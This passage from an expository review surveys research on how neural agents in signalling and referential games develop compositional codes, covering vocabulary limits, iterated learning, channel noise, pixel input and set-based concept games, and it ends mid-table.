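In a useful test from Steinert-Threlkeld, Jakub is a skilful rock climber and also a cook. It doesn't follow that he is a skilful cook, as it would if "skilful" simply named a set of people.

Most of Baroni's examples pass the test. A dead cat that is also a pet is a dead pet, a running sister who is a doctor is a running doctor, and a hungry child who is a goalkeeper is a hungry goalkeeper. "Rat near" passes too, at least within one kitchen, where the same distance counts as near for rats and apples. "Apple eaten" also passes, but the set of apples has to include things that used to be apples, because an eaten apple may no longer exist.

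"Rat big" fails because a big rat is not a big animal. "Potatoes out", from Baroni's pantry game, fails because being out is not a property of any potato. The message means that there are no potatoes, so "out" is more like "not" than like "rotten".

"Full" and "rotten" are conjunctive but still hard to learn. Baroni points out that different foods rot in different ways, so an agent that recognises rotten chicken may not recognise a rotten tomato. But a rotten tomato is still rotten when we call it a fruit or a piece of food, so there is a set of rotten things, even though it is difficult to learn what belongs in it.

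### Why ordinary games produce only intersections

In most signalling games, agents have no chance to develop anything like "biggest". Steinert-Threlkeld proves this for games that meet three conditions: the agents communicate about a fixed set of situations, success means identifying the right one, and all messages have the same length.

For each symbol in a message from a perfect code, we can list all the situations in which the sender puts that symbol in that position. The true situation must be on every list. If another situation were on every list too, the sender would use the same message for both, and the receiver could not tell them apart. This can't happen in a perfect code, so the lists have exactly one situation in common.

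The decoding of *1 0* in D illustrated the proof, which works just as well for E. In E, 2 in first place goes with "cat eaten", "apple big" and "apple eaten", while 2 in second place goes with "rat big", "rat eaten" and "apple eaten". Only "apple eaten" is on both lists, so *2 2* means "apple eaten". Being trivially compositional in this sense is therefore no evidence that a code has words for objects and properties.

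The result also seems to conflict with what the "rat big" example showed, since A decodes "rat big" by intersection like everything else. But the two intersections involve different sets. In A, *x* stands for the three situations rat big, cat big and apple big. The experimenter has already judged the rat by the standard for rats and put "big" in the input. A sender that received the animals' measurements would have to make that judgement itself.

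Korbak and colleagues built counterparts of A, B, D and E to test scores for compositionality, and their classification differs again:

| | **A** | **B** | **C** | **D** | **E** |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| **Frege's principle with no limits on meanings** | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| **Naïve compositionality (Kharitonov and Baroni)** | yes | yes | yes | no | no |
| **Decoding by intersecting situations (Steinert-Threlkeld)** | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
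| **Classification by Korbak and colleagues** | trivial | non-trivial | not included | non-trivial | not compositional |

Korbak and colleagues use "trivial" and "naïve" to mean the same thing, but B shows that a language can be one without being the other. They count B as non-trivial because order matters in B but not in an intersection. If we ignore position, B's 1 means "cat or eaten" and its 2 means "apple or near". Intersecting these leaves both "cat near" and "apple eaten", and we need the order to tell which is meant. The ambiguity disappears if we count 1 in first place and 1 in second place as different symbols, so the disagreement about B is about what counts as a symbol.

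The disagreement over D concerns which meanings a symbol may have. In Steinert-Threlkeld's proof, a symbol can mean any set of situations, however arbitrary. Korbak and colleagues start from the experimenter's list of shapes and colours, and each of D's symbols depends on both shape and colour. For deciding whether agents have a reusable word for "eaten", naïve compositionality is the most useful of these standards, because it separates A, B and C from the rest. But a code that handled "biggest" or "not" correctly would fail it. Kharitonov and Baroni acknowledge this, and call the definition "naïve" because it only works when complex meanings are plain collections of simple ones.

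### A game that needs "biggest"

Steinert-Threlkeld no longer kept the set of situations fixed. In the Extremity Game, both agents see a new group of objects in each round, and the sender has to point out one of them. The objects differ on up to three scales, such as size and shade, and each object is at the top or bottom of at least one scale. A message has two symbols, one from a set with as many symbols as there are scales and one from a set of two. A good code would use one symbol for the scale and the other for the end of the scale, such as "size" and "most". A fixed list of big things wouldn't help, because the same circle can be the biggest in one round and the smallest in the next.

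The networks picked the right object in over 95 per cent of new games with one or two scales, but in only about 70 per cent with three. Senders paired with ordinary receivers did not develop the expected code. Their messages for the biggest and smallest objects differed in both symbols, although both messages were about size.

The result was better with a receiver that used the first symbol to choose a scale and then saw only the objects on it. In an example with three scales, one symbol reliably indicated the scale and the other indicated the direction. This shows that networks can learn to use a symbol that modifies another. It is weaker evidence that they would invent this arrangement, since the design had already given each symbol its role, as Steinert-Threlkeld acknowledges.

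### Has the term changed its meaning?

Rorot and Rączaszek-Leonardi (2023), in *Understanding "Compositionality" in Research on Language Emergence*, argue that some of this confusion comes from a gradual shift in what researchers mean by compositionality. Philosophers of language start with words whose meanings they know and ask how a hearer gets from these to the meaning of the whole. They contrast compositionality with contextuality, where the meaning of a word depends on the sentence around it. Frege explicitly stated only the principle of contextuality, although both principles have become known as Frege's.

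Researchers who study how languages emerge usually know what a whole message means, because they chose the situation it describes. They ask whether parts of the message correspond to parts of that meaning. They contrast this with holism, where only the complete message has a meaning.

The two questions can have different answers. "Was" is holistic in form, since it has no separate parts for "be" and the past tense, but its meaning combines the two in the regular way. Similarly, E's *2 2* has no word for "apple" but still means an apple with a property. "Red apple" and "red brick" are regular in form, but Rorot and Rączaszek-Leonardi argue that "red" means something different in each. A red apple can be red only on the outside, while we expect a red brick to be red all the way through.

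A defender of compositionality could reply that "red" has one meaning, which context completes. A harder case, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy takes from Charles Travis, is a brown maple leaf painted green. "This leaf is green" seems true if we are sorting leaves for decoration and false if we are trying to identify the tree, even though the leaf and the words are the same. Agents that only sort leaves for decoration would never face this problem, so a code that develops in a single-purpose game may be neat partly because the game has only one purpose.

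Rorot and Rączaszek-Leonardi conclude that compositionality is an idealisation that explains only part of how languages work, and that researchers should also study contextuality and holism. They also object that the formal definition turns meanings into fixed logical objects, cut off from bodies and interaction, but concede that this objection is much weaker if the logical objects merely represent meanings. The objection hardly applies to the toy world above, whose nine situations are entries in a list. It applies more to household robots that must work out for themselves what "full" means.

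Their historical argument convincingly describes what the two fields emphasise, though the fields are not completely separate. Korbak and colleagues, for instance, take their general definition directly from Montague. The mismatch also persists in current work. Bailey and colleagues report that many papers on neural agents still define compositionality by quoting Frege's principle, while others define it by whether agents understand new combinations or by how many messages they can build from a few words. A paper that quotes the principle and then checks whether each symbol matches one attribute applies a much stricter standard than the one it quotes, and D would satisfy the principle but fail the check.

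## Training conditions that favour reusable words

Agents can earn the same reward with arbitrary labels as with words for objects and properties, so something besides the reward has to favour the words. Kuciński, Korbak and colleagues (2021) show in *Catalytic Role Of Noise And Necessity Of Inductive Biases* that the objects alone can't do this. If all combinations of colour and shape are equally common, the data look the same after we shuffle the combinations, so that blue squares take the place of red stars and so on. But a code that had separate symbols for colour and shape no longer has them after the shuffle. Any preference for the original code must therefore come from the networks, the training or the task.

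### Too few symbols for labels

One way to discourage labels is to give the agents too few symbols to label every object. Kottur, Moura and colleagues (2017) tried this in *Natural Language Does Not Emerge 'Naturally' in Multi-Agent Dialog* with 64 objects, one for each combination of four colours, four shapes and four styles, such as dotted or filled. The answerer sees an object. The questioner has to report two of its attributes, for example colour and shape, and only the questioner knows which two. In each of two rounds, the questioner sends one symbol and the answerer sends one back. Both agents get a reward of 1 if both reported values are right, and −10 otherwise.

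The agents trained on 80 per cent of the objects and reached a perfect score on these in all three versions of the game. The versions differed on the remaining objects:

| | Questioner's symbols | Answerer's symbols | Answerer's memory | Both values right | At least one right |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| **Large vocabulary** | 64 | 64 | yes | 25.6% | 79.5% |
| **One symbol per attribute and value** | 3 | 12 | yes | 38.5% | 88.4% |
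| **Minimal vocabulary** | 3 | 4 | no | 74.4% | 94.9% |

Guessing would get both values right about 6 per cent of the time and at least one right about 44 per cent of the time.

With 64 symbols, the answerer could send 4,096 different pairs of answers. It mostly ignored the questions and sent a pair that identified the whole object. Some objects had several labels. For example, *14 31* and *40 1* both meant a red filled triangle. The agents had no agreed label for an object they hadn't seen.

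The second version has exactly one symbol for each attribute and each value, but the agents didn't use them that way. The questioner named both attributes with its first symbol, which was possible because there are only three pairs of attributes if we ignore their order. The answerer then had 144 pairs of symbols for 16 combinations of values, and its second symbol meant nothing without the first.

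In the third version, the answerer forgets the first round before the second begins. It therefore gives the same answer whenever it gets the same question about the same object, so the questioner has to ask two different questions. Suppose the questioner always asks X and Y to find out colour and shape. With four possible answers to each, there are 16 pairs of answers for 16 combinations of colour and shape. Each combination needs its own pair, so the answers can't also depend on style. If the questioner asks Y and Z to find out shape and style, then by the same reasoning the answer to Y can't depend on colour, so it must depend on shape alone.

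The agents learned this code, using X to ask for colour, Y for shape and Z for style. The symbol *1* meant blue in answer to X and triangle in answer to Y, so the question determined the symbol's meaning, as position does in a code with shared symbols and a fixed order. Most errors on new objects came from the answerer, which, for example, gave the wrong colour when the questioner had correctly asked for colour.

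This result clearly shows that restrictions can force agents to use reusable words, but it is weaker evidence that agents would use them without those restrictions. If the questioner fixes its questions in advance, only a code with reusable words can get a perfect score. The designer also has to know how many values each attribute has, which would be difficult in a setting like a kitchen.

The third version changed both the vocabulary and the memory. *Emergence of Compositional Language with Deep Generational Transmission* tests the two changes separately. Removing the memory made no difference when one questioner trained with one answerer. In groups of agents, removing it helped slightly when there were few symbols and hurt slightly when there were many. The best results came from a small vocabulary without memory, but the vocabulary seems to have mattered more.

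The rerun also used a harder test. Kottur and colleagues held out random objects, so agents with one word for "red triangle" and another for "red and filled" could still describe a new red filled triangle. The rerun held out every object with certain pairs of values, such as everything green and dotted, and accuracy was much lower in all versions. Results also differed widely between runs, which the original study had not reported.

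Bailey and colleagues conclude from about ten years of such work that a vocabulary smaller than the number of meanings is "clearly necessary" for compositionality. The 12-symbol version shows that a smaller vocabulary isn't sufficient.

### Replacing the learners

Evolutionary linguists have another explanation for reusable words, called iterated learning. Each learner picks up the language from a sample of an older speaker's messages, then passes it on to the next learner. If a message is missing from the sample, the learner can rebuild it only if the message is made of reusable words. Over many generations, regular patterns should therefore survive and exceptions should disappear.

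The explanation applies to neural agents only if they find regular codes easier to learn. In *Ease-of-Teaching and Language Structure from Emergent Communication*, Li and Bowling (2019) tested this with eight colours, four shapes and messages of two symbols. They wrote one regular code, with a symbol for each colour and each shape, and made 100 others by shuffling its messages among the objects. Untrained receivers learned the regular code much faster than the shuffled ones.

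Li and Bowling then let the agents invent their own codes in a referential game with five candidates. In one condition, a sender trained with the same receiver for 300,000 steps. In the other, an untrained receiver replaced the old one every 6,000 steps, so the sender had to teach its code 50 times. Each condition had 1,000 runs, and both ended with about 97 per cent success.

The codes were compared by topographic similarity, which measures the extent to which similar objects get similar messages and is 1 for a perfectly regular code. On average, it rose to 0.59 with replacements and fell to 0.51 without them. In one of the better runs with replacements, it was 0.97, and 31 of the 32 messages consisted of a colour symbol followed by a shape symbol. But the average gain was much smaller, and most of the codes were still far from regular.

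A group of receivers did not help more, even though it can contain beginners and experts at the same time. When Li and Bowling replaced one of ten receivers at a time, similarity stayed near 0.56. It rose to 0.59 only when they replaced all ten at once.

Li and Bowling's explanation is that the sender's old code has to stop working before the sender will change it. When a single receiver is replaced by a beginner, success drops to 20 per cent, which is chance level with five candidates. With ten receivers it drops only to about 82 per cent, because nine still understand the old code. The training objective includes a small bonus for varied messages, which has more influence when the reward collapses. The sender then tries new messages, drops some old ones and may settle on a code that is easier to learn. When Li and Bowling halved the bonus, the sender explored too little for the replacements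 to have a visible effect, so new learners alone are not enough.

Ren, Guo and colleagues (2020), in *Compositional Languages Emerge in a Neural Iterated Learning Model*, replaced the sender as well. Their world had 64 objects with two attributes of eight values each. Every generation went through three phases:

1. A new sender studied messages from the previous sender, and a new receiver then practised with the new sender.
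2. The two played a referential game and adjusted their code together.
3. The sender described the objects, and its messages became the lessons for the next generation.

The first phase works best if it is short, but not too short. A sender that studies an irregular code learns the regular parts first, so for a while its messages are more regular than the code it is studying. With more study, it learns the exceptions too. After 80 generations, topographic similarity was about 0.20 if the sender had studied for 100 rounds, 0.94 for 2,000 rounds and 0.84 for 8,000 rounds.

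The second phase is needed because the easiest codes to learn use the same message for every object. An example by Ren and colleagues has two colours, two shapes and four possible messages, which allows 256 codes. Only 24 of them give each object its own message, and 8 of those are compositional. Four codes use a single message for everything, and agents that used them would lose the game.

Ren and colleagues also tested the agents on eight held-out objects. Accuracy was 84.7 per cent when they replaced both agents, 59.8 per cent when they replaced only the sender, 9.4 per cent when they replaced only the receiver and 13.6 per cent when they replaced neither. When they held out half of the objects, accuracy was still 55.8 per cent with both agents replaced, compared with 10.2 per cent with neither replaced.

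These results may explain why studies disagree about gradual replacement. Li and Bowling found that it did little, but *Emergence of Compositional Language with Deep Generational Transmission* reports a clear benefit in groups of five questioners and five answerers, where one of each was replaced at a time. Accuracy on new combinations rose from 13 to 46 per cent in the best configuration. The choice of whether to replace the oldest, the worst or random agents made no consistent difference. The two findings are compatible if Ren and colleagues are right that replacing the sender matters most, because the second study replaced agents that describe objects, while Li and Bowling kept the same sender throughout.

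Replacing agents with new learners can also fail to produce reusable words, because it favours codes that are easy to learn, whether or not they are compositional. *The Emergence of Compositional Languages for Numeric Concepts Through Iterated Learning* (2019) compares three ways of coding the input. With one of them, receivers learned the agents' invented codes more easily than compositional ones, and topographic similarity ended up much lower than with the other two.

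### Common and rare meanings

In these experiments every object comes up equally often, whereas people in a household might need to say "milk empty" every day and "piano wet" never. *Evolving language compositionality in a frequency-structured meaning space* (De Ponte, Gaines-White and colleagues, 2026) tests how unequal frequencies affect iterated learning. In its model, a meaning is a list of 16 yes-or-no facts, such as whether something is large or black, and a message is a string of 16 zeros and ones. Each pupil learns from 320 of the tutor's messages, although there are 65,536 possible meanings. It also practises by itself, turning meanings into messages and back again.

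When all meanings were equally common, the language became regular and stable within about 20 generations. De Ponte and colleagues then made a few whole meanings much more common than the rest. The second most common meaning appeared half as often as the most common, the third appeared a third as often, and so on. The language still became regular, but the expressions for the most common meanings took longest to do so. A pupil meets these meanings often enough to memorise their expressions, whereas it can only express a rare meaning by following the general pattern. English has a similar contrast between the common, irregular verb "be" and the rarer, regular verb "research".

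Making some facts more common than others had a much worse effect. The most common fact was true in half of the meanings, the second in a quarter and the third in about a sixth. By the same rule, the rarest fact would be true in about 3 per cent of meanings, or roughly 10 of a pupil's 320 lessons, which gives the pupil little reason to learn a symbol for it. Pupils almost never reproduced their tutors' messages exactly, and no stable language developed in 50 generations, although the most common facts did get fairly reliable symbols.

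This is a problem for a language of objects and properties, because some properties are rare. "Milk empty" could remain an unanalysed label without much harm, but a household would need a word for "burning" even if it almost never used it. However, the pupils in this model don't play a game with a partner, and agents might develop a word for a rare property if their task penalised them heavily for missing a fire.

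### A noisy channel

Replacing a network with an untrained one adds noise to the learning process, and Kuciński and colleagues asked whether noise alone would be enough to favour reusable words. In their theoretical model, each symbol has a probability ε of changing into a different one before it reaches the receiver.

The codes for rats, cats and apples show why this could help. In the code with shared symbols and a fixed order, "apple eaten" is *2 1*. If the second symbol changes to 2, the receiver decodes "apple near" and still gets the object right. In the entangled code, "apple eaten" is *1 0*. If the second symbol changes to 1, the receiver decodes "cat big" and gets both the object and the property wrong, as it does after any other single error in that code.

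With ε = 0.1, the average number of wrong parts per message is 0.2 for the fixed-order code and 0.37 for the entangled one. But the whole message is right equally often with both codes, in 0.9 × 0.9 = 81 per cent of cases. Noise therefore favours separate words only if the agents get credit for being partly right. In a game like Kottur and colleagues', where one wrong value is penalised as much as two, noise would favour neither code.

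Kuciński and colleagues prove the general result for a loss that increases with the number of wrong attributes. They assume that a message has one symbol per attribute, that there are as many symbols as values, and that no two objects share a message. The codes with the lowest loss are then exactly the compositional ones, provided that

0 < ε < (n − 1)/n,

where n is the number of symbols. At the upper limit, every symbol is equally likely to arrive whatever the sender chose, so the message carries no information. For five symbols the limit is 0.8.

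Trained networks tolerate much less noise than that. In the main experiment, the sender saw pictures of objects in four shapes and four colours, and sent two symbols from a set of five. Average topographic similarity over 100 runs was 0.79 without noise and peaked at 0.87 with a noise level of 0.1. At higher noise levels the average declined, as some runs produced very regular codes and others learned poorly. Accuracy fell as the noise increased, even at the levels that raised topographic similarity.

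The best noise level depends on the setup. With eight symbols instead of five, noise up to 0.08 didn't help, and 0.24 worked best. With three attributes and three-symbol messages, 0.08 worked best. When Kuciński and colleagues changed the symbols themselves instead of the sender's probabilities, the useful levels were about a tenth as large. Letting the agents train without noise first also helped. With a noise level of 0.15, similarity reached 0.90 if the noise began after 2,700 updates and 0.85 if it began after 200.

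The agents' words followed the division that the designer had built into the loss, and noise didn't determine which parts they named. The receiver had one output for colour and another for shape, and its loss counted errors in each. When Kuciński and colleagues replaced these outputs with two arbitrary mixtures of colour and shape, the agents developed a code that was compositional with respect to the mixtures.

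The codes also transferred poorly. When Kuciński and colleagues held out some combinations of colour and shape from training, the sender's messages for these didn't fit the pattern it used for the rest. They fit much better after about 50 further updates on the full set of pictures. So an agent can have a regular code for everything it has seen without extending it to new combinations.

### Learning one property at a time

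A designer can also train agents on simpler subtasks before the target task requires them to combine anything. Kuciński and colleagues note that Korbak and colleagues took this approach. It is known as template transfer, an idea from Barrett and Skyrms in which agents carry what they learned in one game over to another.

A simple version has three colours and three shapes. In the first game, only the colour matters and the sender has three symbols. It needs all three to distinguish the colours, so none of them can also depend on the shape. A second game does the same for shape with three other symbols. If the receiver then has to identify whole objects, the sender can succeed at once by using one symbol from each game. An entangled code would require the receiver to unlearn the meanings it learned in the first two games.

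In Skyrms's game with two senders, the meanings stay separate because each sender sees only part of the situation. The order of the lessons has a similar effect here.

The method is plausible as a model of children, who learn many words before they combine them. It doesn't explain where the division into colour and shape comes from, because the designer chose the lessons. Separate lessons come close to building in what Baroni wanted agents to discover for themselves. They would be less objectionable if they arose naturally from different tasks, for example if one robot sorted laundry by colour and another stacked boxes by shape.

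### Sometimes one thing, sometimes two

In most games, every message must convey the same number of attributes. If agents always need both colour and shape, they never need the word "red" on its own. In *Varying Meaning Complexity to Explain and Measure Compositionality*, Bosc (2022) takes up De Beule and Bergen's 2006 proposal that the amount to be said has to vary. An agent might need to convey "red" in one round, "square" in the next and "red square" in a third.

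Bosc argues that such variation is realistic and could explain both adjectives like "red", which combine with a noun by intersection, and the way sentences express who did what to whom. Bosc describes results with attention-based networks as promising.

Varying the task may lead agents to reuse words, because a symbol that already works for "red" can also serve in "red square". It also makes the words easier for researchers to find, since they can compare the message for "red square" with the messages for "red" and "square". Bosc bases a score called concatenability on such comparisons. These two effects are easy to confuse, but only the first changes the code. Even when the task varies, the agents could still use a separate label for each meaning, since three colours, three shapes and nine combinations require only 15 labels.

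Ohmer, Duda and Bruni (2022), in *Emergence of hierarchical reference systems in multi-agent communication*, varied which attributes of an object were relevant. The sender received an object and a list of its relevant attributes. For a red dotted circle, the target could be any circle if only shape was relevant, but had to be a red circle if colour was relevant too. Each of the other candidates lacked just one relevant attribute, so the sender couldn't safely leave out any attribute on the list.

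The agents learned the game well and could handle new objects. They found it harder to leave out a value, such as red, that they always needed to mention in training. They still managed this in 84.8 per cent of cases with three attributes of 16 values, and in 94.4 per cent with four attributes of eight values. When less was relevant, they sent shorter messages or repeated the symbols that mattered. In most worlds they also used between one and three symbols that seemed to mean "this attribute doesn't matter".

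Ohmer and colleagues suggest that agents are encouraged to develop reusable words when they need to express the same value in both general and specific descriptions. However, average topographic similarity was only 0.42. They support the suggestion by comparing their results with earlier studies of ordinary referential games, and differences in the networks and objects could explain some of the contrast.

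In their experiments, compositionality scores rose as the vocabulary grew from 9 to 36 symbols, which seems to contradict the results of Kottur and colleagues. But the world in these experiments, with four attributes of eight values each, has more than 6,000 different descriptions. Even 36 symbols are far too few to give each description its own label, so Bailey and colleagues' condition was met throughout.

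A small vocabulary can prevent agents from labelling each object separately, but one that is too small also prevents them from giving each property value its own symbol. Agents with nine symbols have to use the same symbol for a colour and a shape and rely on position to tell them apart. Ohmer and colleagues' agents preferred codes in which position mattered little, but giving each of the 32 values its own symbol takes at least 32 symbols.

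### Need or environment

These experiments do not clearly show whether agents name parts because the task requires it or because the objects have parts. Mankewitz and Hawkins (2025), in *Function shapes form*, separated these two explanations in an experiment with people. They recruited 450 pairs of English speakers, who typed to each other in a chat box. In each of 64 rounds, both partners saw four abstract black shapes, and one described the target so that the other could pick it out.

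In two of the three conditions, the 16 shapes came from combining four top halves with four bottom halves. The conditions differed only in which shapes appeared together:

- **Shared parts in the same round.** The four shapes combined two tops with two bottoms, so naming one half always left two candidates.
- **Shared parts in different rounds.** No two shapes on the screen had a half in common, so naming either half was enough.

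In the third condition, each shape had its own top and its own bottom, and no half appeared in more than one shape.

Mankewitz classified a sample of descriptions from the final rounds. When shapes in the same round shared parts, 89.7 per cent of the descriptions mentioned both halves. When they didn't, 69.2 per cent mentioned only one half, as in "diamond bottom". The set of shapes had the same structure in both conditions, and people had seen the same parts recombined just as often, so structure in the environment was not enough to make them name both parts.

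This is strong evidence about when people combine words, but weaker evidence about when they have reusable words. Someone who calls four different shapes "diamond bottom" has a reusable name for a part and doesn't need a second name. Mankewitz and Hawkins acknowledge that these people may have been able to produce full descriptions, and suggest testing them on new combinations. The participants already spoke English, so they didn't have to invent the idea of combining words.

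For neural agents, the choice of candidates matters in a different way, because the sender usually can't see them. In Li and Bowling's game, three of the other 31 objects have the target's colour. If four different distractors come up at random, the chance that none of them shares it is

(27 × 26 × 25)/(31 × 30 × 29) ≈ 0.65.

Naming only the colour is enough in about two rounds out of three, and naming only the shape is enough in about one out of three. A person who saw the candidates could leave out the other word in those rounds. The sender can't see them, so it has to include both words every time to be safe and gets no practice in using them separately. Ohmer and colleagues' list of relevant attributes gives the sender some of the information that people get from seeing the candidates.

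### Charging for long messages

People in all three conditions used fewer words as the game went on. Their descriptions were longest when they needed both parts and shortest when one was enough, so they saved effort by dropping a part only when it was unnecessary. Despite this result, penalising neural agents for each symbol can hinder them from developing words just as easily as it can help.

With six symbols and all nine coloured shapes equally common, a code with one word for the colour and one for the shape always needs two symbols per object. The agents could instead give six objects a single symbol each and use two symbols for each of the other three, for an average of 12/9, or about 1.3. If training penalises each symbol, the agents do better with labels for whole objects than with separate words for colour and shape.

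The result changes if the agents sometimes have to convey only a colour or only a shape. There are now 15 meanings, of which six are a single colour or shape and nine are combinations of the two. Six reusable words cover the single meanings with one symbol each and the combinations with two, for a total of 24 symbols. No code can be shorter, because there are only six one-symbol messages and the other nine meanings need at least two symbols each. A penalty on length therefore no longer works against reusable words, but it doesn't favour them either, since a code that assigned the same nine two-symbol messages to the combinations arbitrarily would be just as short.

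## Learning from images which property several objects share

A word such as "red" is useful as a predicate only if it applies to things that are otherwise different, such as red hair and red tomatoes (Baroni's examples). In an attribute-value world, the experimenter has already grouped these things by giving each input the same entry, colour:RED. With one-hot coding, every red object has a 1 in the same position, so the sender only has to connect that position with a symbol.

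A colour picture of 124 by 124 pixels consists of 46,128 numbers, three for each pixel, and none of them stands for the colour of an object. If a red ball rolls across the floor, its colour shows up in different numbers. Two pictures of a red ball in opposite corners can therefore have less in common, pixel by pixel, than pictures of a red ball and a blue box in the same corner. Before the sender can have a word for "red", its network has to find something that red objects share and other objects lack. Baroni considers it even harder to separate a participant from its action in a moving scene, and suggests that this could be left for later.

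### Lists and pixels in the same game

*Emergence of Linguistic Communication from Referential Games with Symbolic and Pixel Input* (Lazaridou, Hermann and colleagues, 2018) tested both kinds of input with the same game and training method. The symbolic input described 463 everyday concepts, such as cat, sofa and car, by lists of 573 yes-or-no attributes, such as having a tail or being black. The receiver chose among five candidates. With messages of up to ten symbols, the agents were right in 98.5 per cent of training rounds and in 81.6 per cent of rounds about concepts they hadn't met.

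Similar concepts tended to get similar messages. The messages for 32 per cent of the mammals began with the same two symbols. But untrained networks also gave somewhat similar messages to similar concepts, because similar inputs tend to produce similar outputs. So a list that places cats near dogs creates some order in the messages before the agents learn anything.

For the pixel games, a simulator drew single objects in eight colours and five shapes, at varying positions and on floors of varying colour. The vision networks started untrained and learned only from success in the game. Small changes to the game had a large effect on what the messages described:

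| Game | Other candidates | Change to the images | Test accuracy | Different messages | What they described |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| **A** | 19 | none | 93.6% | 1,068 | position |
| **B** | 1 | none | 93.4% | 13 | nothing recognisable |
| **C** | 1 | receiver sees the target in another place | 85.7% | 8 | mainly colour |
| **D** | 1 | as in C, with five colours and five shapes in equal numbers | 89.9% | 5 | colour |

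In game D, the agents used five messages to sort the objects perfectly by colour, so a single message covered red boxes, red spheres and every other red object. They had found a shared property in raw images, but only after the designers had made position useless, and they never added a word for shape.

They had little reason to. With five equally common colours and one other candidate, the two objects have the same colour in about one round in five, and the receiver then guesses right half the time. A sender that names only the colour should therefore succeed in

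1 − 1/5 × 1/2 = 90 per cent

of rounds, which is almost exactly what happened. Naming only the shape would have worked equally well. Lazaridou and colleagues also tested how much a simple classifier could recover from the sender's internal vectors in game D. It identified the colour in 82 per cent of cases and the shape in only 47 per cent, so the sender's network seems to have had trouble separating shape from the rest of the image.

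### Agents that agree on something other than concepts

Bouchacourt and Baroni (2018), in *How agents see things*, found a case where, unlike in game D, it was unclear what the agents had agreed on. They repeated the 2016 game by Lazaridou, Peysakhovich and Baroni in which both agents see the same two photographs. A pretrained vision network again processed the photographs first, so two pictures of avocados already had similar vectors when they reached the agents.

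Bouchacourt and Baroni calculated how similar each pair of photographs was in the input, in the sender's internal vectors and in the receiver's, then correlated the three sets of similarities. In successful runs, the correlation was 0.98 between the two agents but only 0.33 between either agent and the input. Two avocado pictures had a similarity of 0.82 in the input and −0.27 in the sender, while a picture of a cabin in a field and one of a telephone had a similarity of 0.02 in the input and 0.94 in the sender.

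Next, the agents played with pairs of random noise patterns, which contain no objects. They still picked the right pattern 95 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. When the other pattern became the target, the sender's preferred symbol changed in more than 99 per cent of pairs. This suggests that the sender used symbols to compare the two patterns, a bit like saying "the darker one", rather than to name a property of either one alone.

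In a second version, the agents saw different photographs of the same two concepts. For example, each saw a different beaver, which should have encouraged them to rely on what beavers have in common. The correlation with the input rose only to about 0.4, and only 19 of 100 runs reached 80 per cent success. These agents also did well with noise, reaching 87 per cent success.

Success with noise shows that the agents could manage without concepts, but it doesn't prove that they ignored concepts when they had photographs. The fact that their representations of pictures of the same concept became less similar is better evidence. The design of the game partly explains this, since a sender that sees both candidates can simply compare them. In Havrylov and Titov's game the sender sees only the target, but as *The emergence of visual semantics through communication games* (2021) notes, agents can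 also win such games by turning low-level details of the image into a code that identifies it.

### Choosing symbols by listening to oneself

Choi, Lazaridou and de Freitas (2018), in *Compositional Obverter Communication Learning from Raw Visual Input*, had more success getting agents to describe both colour and shape from pixels. Their objects also came in eight colours and five shapes. The sender describes its image, and the receiver looks at another image and has to decide whether both show the same kind of object. Objects of the same kind usually appear in different positions, so the agents can't rely on individual pixels.

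The sender chooses its message by a method called the obverter, which uses its own understanding as a stand-in for the receiver's:

1. The sender tries each of the five available symbols as the first symbol of the message.
2. For each, it calculates how likely it would be, as a receiver, to judge that the message fits its own image.
3. It keeps the best symbol, then chooses the next one in the same way.
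4. It stops once the probability passes a threshold or the message has 20 symbols.

Only the receiver's weights change after a round, so no gradient has to pass through the discrete message. Both agents learn because they take turns as the receiver. The method relies on the two agents interpreting messages alike, which they don't do at first.

In early trials the agents communicated only colour. A receiver given only the colour of the sender's object answers correctly for 36 of the 40 kinds of object it might see, or 90 per cent. Accuracy stalled at 90 to 92 per cent. Choi and colleagues therefore made at least 20 per cent of the rounds pair objects of the same colour but different shapes.

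After about 7,000 rounds with the new mix, accuracy was 93 per cent, but each agent had dozens of strings for the same kind of object and the two agents used different ones. By round 16,760, accuracy was 98 per cent and the agents had largely settled on the same one to four strings for each kind. A red box was *aaaac*, a red cylinder *aaac*, a red sphere *aac* and a red capsule *ac*, sometimes with *e* in place of *c*. The number of *a*'s gave the shape and the last symbol gave the colour.

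The rest of the code was less regular. Blue, white, cyan and magenta objects mostly had *b*'s where the others had *a*'s, so there were two words for "box", depending on the colour. The string for the cyan box, however, was 20 *a*'s. Choi and colleagues could fit grey objects into the pattern only by assuming that the word for grey deletes part of the word for the shape. An observer who allows such rules can find words in quite irregular strings.

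Another run left five kinds of object out of training. When both agents saw the same new kind, the receiver recognised this in 80 to 100 per cent of tests. When one agent saw a new kind and the other saw each of the 40 kinds in turn, accuracy was 90 to 97 per cent, but a receiver that always answered "different" would be right 97.5 per cent of the time.

### Describing a set of objects

In all these games, the target is a single object, which always has several properties. If the sender sees a blue circle and sends *k*, then *k* could mean "blue", "circle" or "blue circle". Mu and Goodman (2021) avoid this ambiguity in *Emergent Communication of Generalizations* by having the sender describe a set of objects. If the targets are a blue circle, a blue square and a blue star, blue is the only one of these properties they share.

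A few targets are usually enough to rule out the other meanings. With five equally common shapes, the chance that *n* randomly chosen blue objects all have the same shape is

(1/5)^(n−1).

That is 1 in 5 for two objects, 1 in 25 for three and about 1 in 2 million for ten.

Mu and Goodman compared three games:

- **Reference game.** Both agents see the same images, and the target is one object, repeated.
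- **Set reference game.** Both agents see the same images, and there are several different targets that belong to one concept, such as "blue".
- **Concept game.** There are also several different targets, but the receiver sees other members of the concept than the sender does.

In a round of the concept game with coloured shapes, the program first picks one of 312 concepts, such as "blue", "red triangle", "red or white" or "not yellow and circle". The sender gets ten images that fit the concept and ten that don't, all labelled. Its vision network turns each image into a vector. The sender averages the vectors of the images that fit and, separately, those of the images that don't, then produces a message of up to five symbols from the two averages. The receiver then judges separately whether each of its own 20 images fits the concept, and the loss adds up its errors.

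The message now works like a predicate in logic in one respect, because the receiver applies it to one object at a time and gets a yes or a no. It is still not a predication, because no part of it identifies the object it is about.

Mu and Goodman ran the games with coloured shapes and with photographs of birds. In the set and concept games with birds, each concept was a species. The table gives accuracy on familiar and new concepts, where chance is 50 per cent. Uncertainty measures how much the sender's messages for one concept vary. The last column shows how well messages and concepts can be predicted from each other, from 0 for chance to 1 for a perfect match.

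| | Familiar concepts | New concepts | Uncertainty (bits) | Match |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| **Shapes, reference** | 97% | 98% | 7.3 | 0.04 |
| **Shapes, set reference** | 92% | 87% | 3.9 | 0.59 |
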